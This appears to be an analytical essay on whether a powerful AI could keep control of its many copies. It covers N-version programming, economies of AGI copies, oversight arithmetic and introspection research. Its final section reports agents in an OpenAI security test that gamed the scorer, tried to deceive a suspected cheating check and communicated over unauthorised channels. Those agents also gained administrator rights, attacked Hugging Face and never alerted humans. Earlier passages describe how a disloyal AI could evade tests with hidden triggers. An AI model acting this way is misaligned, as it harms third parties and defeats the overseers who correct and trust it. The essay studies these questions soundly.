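The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without communicating. The programs had to decide, among other things, whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both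 universities, so using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults.

The experiment used one fairly small program, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience. But the version by the programmer with the most experience of such systems also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that they are useless.

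It is also hard to show that a particular set of programs is free of this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the high reliability that life-critical software needs. Joint failures would have to be so rare that no practical test would run long enough to measure them. The question has become topical again because language models make programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many implementations of the same specification.

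Majority voting helps less with identical copies of a program than with Knight and Leveson's programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that duplicate hardware works well because physical wear makes components fail at different times. Copies of a program do not wear out, and they share all their faults. If three copies of a deterministic program each fail once in a thousand runs and always receive the same input, their majority vote also fails once in a thousand runs.

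Disloyalty can spread in the same way. If a certain input makes one copy of the program turn traitor, it will do the same to every copy that receives it. A system designed to survive 33 traitors out of 100 could go from none to 100 in a single step. Refereed delegation would not help, because the copies would all return the same false result and the client would accept it. Freivalds' test would still work, since it checks the answer against the task, not against other copies' answers.

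## One mind run as many copies

Copies of a program share its faults, which makes them poor checks on each other. They may also share its aims, in which case they might have no reason to be disloyal. Tivy's second premise, that some of a large mind's parts will want different things from the whole, looks weakest for an economy or organisation whose workers are all copies of one AI.

### What copies save

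Wei Dai described such an economy in 2019, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do with their minds. In many industries, larger firms have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more customers. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, and firms stop growing when it cancels the gains from size.

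Dai attributes almost all of this cost to differences in values. Employees have aims of their own, so employers pay for audits and incentives, and both sides withhold information. If every worker were instead an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, audits and the office politics that Jackall described would serve no purpose, and the company could grow far larger than any today. Dai sees no efficiency reason to stop short of having copies of one AGI run the whole economy. Some countries might therefore put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete the rest.

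Part of the gain would come from merging monopolies. Suppose a country's only mill sells flour to its only bakery. Flour for one cake costs the mill $20 to make, the bakery has no other costs, and at a price of *P* dollars customers buy 100 − *P* cakes a day. The mill earns most by charging $60 for that flour, and the bakery then earns most by charging $80 for the cake. The bakery sells 20 cakes a day, and together the two firms make a daily profit of $1,200. If one owner runs both and passes the flour on at cost, the best price for a cake is $60. The business then sells 40 cakes a day and makes $1,600, and customers pay less. A merger of human firms may lose the extra $400 to quarrels between managers, while copies with one aim could keep it.

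The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that copies would still differ in knowledge and skills, and that passing information between them takes time and effort. At the large companies where he had worked, he had trouble because the company's plan was too large and complicated for him to understand, not because he disagreed with its aims.

Dai answered with a model from Robin Hanson, in which each division runs almost like a separate company. A chief executive steps in only when coordination would bring a clear gain, for example to set the price of flour between the mill and the bakery. Such a merged company needs little more communication than separate firms do. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outsiders, so the company would lose one way to tell which ones were doing badly. Dai suggested separate accounts, so that the chief executive could close a division that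 lost money, but granted that a division's value to the others might be hard to judge.

By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims do more harm than poor communication. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also written that people with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets.

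The problems Shah described would make an organisation of copies slower and more wasteful, but they give no copy a motive to revolt. Separate accounts could create one if the divisions came to care about their own profits, just as a part that cares only about stairs builds too many of them. A copy that cared about the whole company would use its accounts only as information, and would close its own division if they showed that doing so was best for the company.

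### When copies want different things

Copying a mind does not guarantee that the copies will agree. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves. Each copy of a human brain would pursue its own happiness, so the copies could come into conflict. If a woman who wants her house to herself makes a copy of her mind, two people will each want the same house to themselves. If she mainly wants a certain forest to survive, she and the copy can work together.

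An organisation of copies therefore needs an aim that is the same whichever copy holds it. Dai's workers have one because they all serve the same person. Such an aim would make loyal copies easy to manage, but disloyal copies that shared one would be hard to deter with threats of deletion.

### Separate contexts

In *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, Gietelink Oldenziel goes further than Dai and argues that a unified AGI would need no internal economy. People use prices and contracts because they cannot look into each other's minds, learn slowly, and lose much of what they know when they explain it. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass that knowledge to another AI as easily as copying a file, by giving it the relevant weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. One could even combine many AIs into a single AI almost as good at each task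 as whichever of them was best at it.

Theory supports this last claim for prediction. Suppose a predictor combines the forecasts of 1,000 experts and starts by giving each of them equal weight. Whatever series of events follows, the predictor will have given it at least a thousandth of the probability that the best expert gave it. A thousandth is about the chance of guessing ten coin tosses in a row, and this limit stays the same however long the series is. But the predictor has to run all 1,000 experts, so the combined mind needs as much computing power as the separate ones did.

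Several commenters on the essay objected that a capable AI still needs the right context for each job. One noted that the best language models are better than specialised systems at nearly everything, but that no single copy does all of it at once. Each copy works from its own instructions and documents. Another copy can take these over, but it can consider only a limited amount of text at once. If copies keep learning by changing their weights, those weights may become incompatible, and a skill one copy learns may not transfer to another.

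Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a summary is usually enough. People become competent in most jobs within about six months to three years, and an AI would already have the general skills, so it would only have to learn some facts about particular colleagues and customers. This is plausible for ordinary jobs but less convincing when a copy has to keep information secret, such as a client's plans. Another commenter thought such secrets might make the copies behave like separate agents.

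Another objection was that an AI accepting weights from elsewhere has to make sure they do not change its aims, much as a programmer installing someone else's software has to worry about hidden faults. If the ruler suspects one copy of disloyalty, sharing weights freely becomes dangerous, because the disloyalty could spread along with the skill.

### What agreement costs

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication agreement requires. In this theory, *N* agents, who may be people or AIs, exchange messages about *M* objectives. They agree when their estimates of how well each objective is met differ by no more than a small amount *ε*, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

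*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

bits, however much computing power they have.

If 1,000 copies have to agree on ten objectives to within one part in 1,024, the base-2 logarithm in the formula is 10 and the result is 100 million bits. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, that is 12.5 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. A million copies would need a million times as much in total, but only 12.5 megabytes each. The amount becomes impractical when the list of objectives is enormous, so Nayebi recommends a short list.

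Agents can have to exchange far more if they start from different beliefs. For one broad class of methods, Nayebi proves a stronger bound that replaces log(1/*ε*) with *Dν* + log(1/*ε*). Here *D* is the number of situations that might arise, and *ν* measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With a billion situations and a *ν* of 0.1, the 1,000 copies would have to exchange about ten million times as much as before.

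Fresh copies of one mind have the same initial beliefs, so *ν* is zero and the extra term disappears. If the copies are ideal reasoners, *ν* stays zero even when they learn different facts, because the facts change what they know but not their initial beliefs. The extra term would therefore also disappear for Shah's copies, which differ in what they know. It might not disappear for copies whose way of judging evidence changed as they learned.

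These figures are minimums, and the real ones could be far higher. The number of messages needed by the method that Nayebi proves will work may grow with the seventh power of *N*, which for 1,000 copies is 10²¹ before multiplying by any other factors. When agents have limited computing power, Nayebi's bound on the number of steps vastly exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, even for two agents with one objective and very loose standards of agreement. Nayebi also assumes that every agent reports honestly, which disloyal parts would not do.

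A ruler does not always need this kind of agreement. A soldier can carry out an order he thinks is mistaken, and a copy could do the same. Agreement matters more when copies have to act before an order can reach them.

### Distance and delay

In an online discussion in 2010, one participant argued that the speed of light would prevent a singleton from keeping full control. An AI that governs a large region needs agents in distant places, and must give each one its own goal. Tight restrictions make these agents less effective, like an army unit that has to ask headquarters before every move, but agents with more freedom may act against the goals of the whole. The participant concluded that even a singleton could not escape the principal-agent problem.

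Signal delays matter more to a faster mind. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a signal that takes one second seems to take about 11.6 days.

| Route of the signal | Time one way | Time as it seems to the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres of optical fibre | 0.5 millionths of a second | half a second |
| Halfway round the Earth by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 28 hours |
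| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Earth to Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | nearly 6 years |
| The Sun to the nearest other star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

A question and its answer take twice as long. On these figures, a ruler on Earth would wait a month for a reply from the Moon, and the ruler's agent there would have that month to think and act alone.

The delay also slows the ruler's own thinking. If its machines are spread around the Earth, any thought that involves all of them takes at least a tenth of a second. In that time, a part that fits into one building can do more than a day's thinking. The ruler could run its parts more slowly. At human speed, even the delay of just over a second for a signal to reach the Moon would feel short. But the parts would lose most of their usefulness, and any rival that did not slow down would gain an advantage.

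Delay forces a ruler to delegate, but it does not by itself turn the agents into rivals. Suppose two distant outposts both set out to mine the same asteroid. They may fight over it if each cares only about its own project, but if both care about the whole, they need only a rule for such cases, for example that the first to send a claim gets the asteroid. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that civilisations that have spread to different galaxies could carry identical copies of a procedure for settling their differences.

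Others in the 2010 discussion compared a singleton to an ant colony. One thought that ants largely avoid the principal-agent problem, and that people suffer from it because evolution made each individual selfish. Another replied that animal bodies have the problem too, as cancer and autoimmune disease. Cancer cells descend from the same fertilised egg as the rest of the body, so common ancestry is not enough to prevent the problem. Someone else pointed out that software can copy itself with far fewer errors than cells do. But a distant agent also has to adapt to local conditions, and perfect copying does not control the changes that come from learning.

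An AI could store its outposts' instructions in memory that cannot be altered and erase the rest of their memory at regular intervals. The outposts would then be loyal but unable to learn much. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the AI would lose if its domain broke up.

### The part and the whole

Tivy's fourth premise concerns parts that are as intelligent as the ruler. If 1,000 parts share the system's computing power, each has about a thousandth of it. None of them equals the whole, but the whole has to watch all 1,000.

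Suppose the system uses 5 per cent of its compute for oversight and divides the other 95 per cent equally among 1,000 parts, giving each part 0.095 per cent. If the overseers watch every part all the time, they can use only 0.005 per cent on each, so a part has 19 times as much compute as its overseer. The overseers can do better by inspecting a few randomly chosen parts at a time.

| Parts under inspection at once | Share of all parts | Overseer's compute for each unit of the part's |
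|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 52 | 5.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 53 |

If the overseers inspect five parts, they can simulate each one even if a simulated step takes ten real steps. In the original inspection game, where theft brings in 10, reliably inspecting 0.5 per cent of parts deters theft if the fine is above 1,990. If the overseers inspect 52 parts, a fine above 182 is enough, but each overseer then only matches the part it inspects. The ruler can spend the same money on frequent shallow inspections or rare deep ones.

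Full-time oversight may still work where checking an answer takes much less compute than finding it. For example, checking the product of two matrices with 10,000 rows using twenty rounds of Freivalds' test takes about 0.6 per cent of the work of the standard multiplication, so an overseer with 5 per cent of the part's compute has more than enough. For work without such shortcuts, the ruler might want one equally powerful watcher for every worker, and the watchers would take half of its compute.

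Parts can also combine, and fifty-three of them together have slightly more compute than all the overseers. In an emergency, the ruler could pause every other part and use 99.9 per cent of the system's compute against a single suspect, which is over 1,000 times what the suspect has. But the ruler would have to know which part to suspect, the pause would have to work, and the programs run on all those machines would have to be trustworthy.

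More compute also helps with some tasks more than others. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, 1,000 machines finish it no sooner than one. A part may be as fast as the whole at such a task, even though the whole is far better at work it can divide. Tivy's premise of equality is therefore false for the system's total compute but roughly true for some skills. It overstates the ruler's ability when the ruler spreads its attention over every part at once.

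### A million years of loyalty

No known organisation has kept control of its parts for ever. In an online exchange in 2026, one writer proposed the word "Lonelyton" for a world order in which a single highest authority has effective control of its domain, but without the permanence that the writer thought "singleton" implied. Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire were Lonelytons in their smaller worlds. According to the writer, such an order must keep becoming more intelligent and capable, or it will stagnate and break up, and its parts will resume their struggle.

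Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require it to last for ever either, but it does require the power to prevent any threat from outside, which these empires lacked. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why past states were unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. A world government of AIs would have no foreign enemies on Earth and no ageing leaders. It is uncertain how much ageing matters, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without it.

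"AGI and Lock-in" argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goals faithfully for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It does not claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution. The paper assumes AIs of roughly human ability, since it holds that the argument does not need superintelligence.

Such an institution would store its goals in minds as well as in documents, because no document can cover every future question. It could keep the original AI, or a detailed simulation of a human brain, and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult case came up. It would use error correction to keep the stored data intact. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of changing in a year. If the institution keeps five copies and restores the majority value every year, the chance of losing the bit in a given year is about 1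 in 100,000. With eleven copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that one earthquake or meteor cannot destroy them all.

Error correction protects what an AI has stored, but not its aims while it learns. Finnveden and colleagues therefore combine several safeguards:

- **Resets.** An AI that does not need a long memory for its task returns often to a state that the institution has tested thoroughly.
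- **Supervision by fresher copies.** The institution cannot keep resetting a researcher who has to study a subject for years. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject must then approve each new design.
- **Comparison.** For an important decision, several fresh copies hear the evidence in different orders and discuss it. A majority vote can remove changes of mind that are effectively random.
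- **A central interpretation.** One source decides what the goals mean in new situations, and supervisors check that the other AIs intend to follow it. If every part kept its own version, small differences could grow into conflicts.

The last of these depends on communication, so it works better within a solar system than between galaxies.

They come closest to Tivy's fourth premise when they discuss testing, but they reach a more optimistic conclusion. A disloyal AI will try to work out whether it is being tested. A tester of equal ability can notice the same clues and use them to design tests that leave the AI unsure. If the AI chooses an action because it would harm the institution, an equally able tester can usually recognise the harm too. On this view, the tester only has to match the AI's ability and does not need to predict its exact choice in advance. Demski and Garrabrant were more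 cautious about relying on outsmarting one's parts, because a treacherous part has to succeed only once.

Some inputs are also impossible to test. A disloyal AI could behave well until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. Nobody can currently find such factors, so testers could not create the situation, but the AI could instantly recognise the right answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closely supervising the AI whenever it receives an input the testers could not have produced, and using tools to read its thoughts directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AIs transparent enough for this.

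The argument rests on strong assumptions. Someone must already have found out how to give AIs the intended goals, although the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would face no competition. The institution must also start with uncontested economic and military power. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and resisting outsiders solid, but are less sure about keeping the AIs' aims constant. They know of no convincing objection, but cannot rule out every source of drift.

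Several things could still defeat the institution. If an argument misleads every copy in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the error. A cautious institution could forbid its AIs to consider troublesome arguments, or even halt philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident of stability on Earth for millions of years, partly because it is compatible with complete stagnation. The writer who proposed the Lonelyton would expect a stagnant order to break up, but stagnation is less dangerous to a ruler that has no rivals and can replace every worn-out machine. Finnveden and colleagues worry more about cyberattacks, because one attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. They also consider alien civilisations a threat, though probably not for billions of years.

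### Copies or specialists

A ruler could also avoid copies and build its system from parts that are as different as possible. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI services together can do everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. One system might translate texts and another design engines, with no single mind in charge of both. Dai thought competition would favour a single AGI, because it would avoid the losses caused by conflicting aims. Shah thought separate services might be easier to build.

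Drexler argues that collusion between AIs is fragile and easy to prevent. It is easiest among a few similar actors who share a history and objectives, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder when many actors have different knowledge and roles, cannot see most of what the others do, and can each spoil the plan by defecting. A ruler can create these conditions by having several systems propose answers and several others criticise them. The ruler can also use fixed systems that remember nothing from one problem to the next, so they cannot build a relationship.

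Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that none exposes it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If they are exact copies with the same information, they all expose it or all fail to, so the chance that none exposes it is 70 per cent. For real specialists, the chance would fall between these two figures, since even programmers who never met made some of the same mistakes.

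The likeness that lets Dai's company avoid audits therefore also makes audits by other copies less useful. It also changes how disloyalty is spread among the parts. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of turning out disloyal. Among 1,000 parts of independent design, about ten will be disloyal, and a system that can tolerate 333 traitors will almost certainly survive. If all 1,000 are copies of one design, the average number of traitors is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is disloyal and a 1 per cent chance that all are, in which case the ruler could lose everything at once.

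### When many agents count as one

Drexler also objects to treating a group of AIs as a single agent, because a client of a group can ask one member for an answer and then ask its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. Jan Kulveit thinks it is often useful to describe both the group and its members as agents, as people do with a company and its departments. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents. Game theory usually treats a coalition or a contract as a different kind of thing from a player, but the theory he wants would describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of object, each with its own beliefs and goals. It would also cover conflicts between the levels, such as when the whole gains power at its parts' expense.

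A comment on Kulveit's post offers a simple model of when a group has intentions of its own. It counts a choice as intended if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it better than every alternative. Take two players who can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, as in matching pennies. Each may have a good reason to toss, believing that the other would foresee and exploit any definite choice. But no goal for the pair as a whole makes tossing two coins the single best option, because tossing gives a random mixture of four outcomes, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of the four directly. So in this model the pair has no aims of its own, even though each player does. If both players instead show a definite side, the pair can count as a single agent, although they may still be opponents.

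Kulveit applies the same idea to people, who also have to manage conflicting wishes. He thinks some people live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, and he prefers an arrangement in which the parts trust the whole. Tivy's ruler is closer to the internal dictatorship. Kulveit hopes for a theory that defines precisely what it means for a whole to treat its parts fairly, but neither his post nor the model in the comment provides one.

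## Many instances of one language model

Organisations of copies already exist in a simple form. A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. Its developer can run thousands of instances at once. Developers call an instance an agent when it can also use tools, for example to run programs or search the web. These systems offer a practical test of Tivy's fourth premise, because no other system is closer in ability to a model than another instance of it. They also show how well instances keep to the work people give them.

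### What would you have answered?

The simplest way to predict what an instance will write is to run another one on the same input. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so two instances with the same input should normally write the same thing. But running the second instance takes as much computation as running the first. Prediction could take less computation if the model could accurately answer a short question about what it would do, without doing it.

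*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have such knowledge. A typical task was to predict the second character the model would write if asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the two should have done equally well. The table shows how often each was right.

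| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 70B** | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could, although GPT-4o was more capable. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The advantage was less than one percentage point in GPT-3.5, an older model.

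The trained models also learned something about their own probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70 per cent of the time, and a model that predicts itself well would give "a" a probability of 70 per cent. On such a test, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, still had an average error of 21.3 points.

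Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by self-simulation, working out its answer internally and then reading off the feature in question. This would explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response. A language model writes roughly a word at a time, and each word takes one pass through the network. A model that has to make its forecast in a single pass cannot simulate the hundreds of passes a story takes, much as Even could not fit 1,000 steps of Odd into its own 1,000.

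Self-knowledge gave no advantage on some questions that a ruler would care about. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time about whether it would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Training a model to predict itself also did not clearly improve its ability to coordinate with another instance of itself.

Copies that keep learning pose a further problem because they become slightly different models. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another company's model, which also changed how it behaved on other prompts. When they asked it to predict its own responses to those prompts, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so its self-knowledge had partly adjusted to the change. But the experiment did not test whether an unchanged copy could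 predict the changed model's behaviour, as a ruler would need to do if its parts kept learning while they worked.

### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model might predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. To rule this out, researchers look for *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that is unavailable to outsiders. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching how much you eat.

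In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models, including near twins that differed only in the random numbers from which their training began. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured the probability each model gave to each sentence, which shows which one it is more likely to write. They then asked the model which sentence was better, and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched a near twin's.

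The experiment found no privileged access. The models were good at grammar by either method, but the two methods often disagreed about the same pair. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar experiment on predicting the next word also found no privileged access. These models, unlike Binder's, were not trained to predict themselves, so the two results do not contradict each other. But Song and her co-authors offer another explanation for Binder's result. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and those differences alone could make each worse at predicting the other.

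Similarly, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judging the sampling temperature used to generate their own text did no better than chance, and no better than another model that read the same text. A model that knew its own temperature would have seemed to be reporting on something inside it.

This matters less to a ruler than to researchers studying machine introspection. A ruler that was itself an instance of the model would resemble its parts as closely as anything can, so it could rely on that resemblance instead of introspection to forecast their behaviour. It would still have the problem that the forecasts were often wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Laine and colleagues gave models situations where two decision rules would serve equally well, and asked which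 one they would use. Every model did only marginally better than chance. This is particularly discouraging because copies that had to act before they could communicate would need to predict exactly this kind of choice.

Jack Lindsey, who wrote that paper at Anthropic, concludes from the earlier studies that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts. He does not think this shows any awareness of how they reach their answers. In his own experiments, first published in 2025, he records the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, adds it to the network while the model is working on something else, and asks whether the model detects anything unusual. Since he put the concept there, he knows the right answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, detected and named the concept about 20 per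 cent of the time. A ruler that relied on such reports would miss about four changes in five, even if the parts reported honestly.

The newest work has not settled whether language models have privileged access to their own activity, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple signals in their own activity, but states that its results neither support nor deny privileged access in models without such training. It suggests testing for such access by training a different model to predict the first one's reports. Other studies test only whether a model can detect interference. One by Fornasiere and colleagues, cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), reports that models recognise two kinds of artificial noise in their activity.

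None of these experiments comes close to exact prediction, even for a single letter. Running a second instance is still the best method, but it must receive the same input as the first. That is easy in a laboratory but hard when agents receive messages from hundreds of others, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026.

### How 1,200 agents found each other

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI can find and use security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in a computing environment meant to be isolated. Each agent's instructions were to use one particular flaw. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

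*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, and most or all of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

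The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that none of its models has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the discussion.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were fetching software from the same internal store, and it left a request for help there. Others found the message and replied, and many were excited to discover other agents. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

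About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. It decided to delegate work and was soon giving out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

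The founder and the coordinator had the same task and were probably instances of the same model, yet they took on quite different roles. Other agents also formed teams with their exact duplicates. The duplicates were useful to each other because each had tried something different.

This behaviour began before July. OpenAI found that on 12 May an agent in a training run had left a note in the shared store, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents discovered such notes the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, among other things, and provided an official tool for agents to work together. In rare cases agents improvised their own channels instead, and the training process rewarded them for it. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases,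 such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply.

### What the agents wanted

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have had perfect marks by submitting the answers at once. A thousand instances of nearly the same model had discussed the question at length without correcting the mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers had made the same errors while working separately.

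The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next morning another discovery gave the agents more access, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join the attack. By that afternoon, about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned it. The agents eventually compromised parts of the company's production systems. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day.

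Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
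| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The two motives are hard to separate, since records of earlier attempts could have helped with both. On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test. They had no grievance against Hugging Face, and neither report describes any ambition to take power from OpenAI.

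Helping other agents comes last in the table, but the board's research often depended on volunteers who would risk failing their own tasks to try something out. Nobody had told the agents to help each other, and each had its own score to earn. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or had already spoiled their chances, and some recruiters applied pressure. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, then apparently went through with it after another agent told it that the information would save hundreds. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

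Tivy expects capable parts to split into factions that each seek independence. These instances worked together, as Dai expected copies to do, but at their employer's expense. They fitted most of Drexler's description of actors that collude easily, because they were alike, shared objectives and could see what the others did. Drexler also expected such groups to be small, but these instances colluded despite their number.

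### The agents that did not join

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board. Many had solvable tasks or small budgets, which gave them less reason to look for help. The reports do not show what these agents would have done if they had found the board, so we cannot count them as loyal.

The choices of agents that did find it are more informative. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, so most of the roughly 500 that never took part had probably finished earlier or arrived later. They asked questions, shared ideas for cheating, and sometimes helped each other solve a task in the intended way.

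Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued in other ways. A third asked the board for consent to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and obeyed when a fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation of a person. Such restraint was rare. The agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" was more typical.

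No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. This matters for any ruler that hopes to have its parts report on each other. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, these agents had no incentive to report and no obvious person to tell.

### What the overseers missed

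OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents without having to predict anything. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the software store as a message board, but decided that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused the store to fail. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator rights, repaired the weaknesses it knew of and replaced the store, which also erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

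OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the board. Somebody in the organisation knew about it, but the information did not reach those leaders in a form they could use. This fits Williamson's account of how control is lost in a chain of command, this time among humans.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped substantially. The agents in the test ran without OpenAI's usual product safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the standard product instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI produced these findings itself, after the fact, and agents that knew about the reviewer might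 have learned to avoid it. But neither precaution requires predicting what a particular agent will do, so both count against Tivy's third premise.

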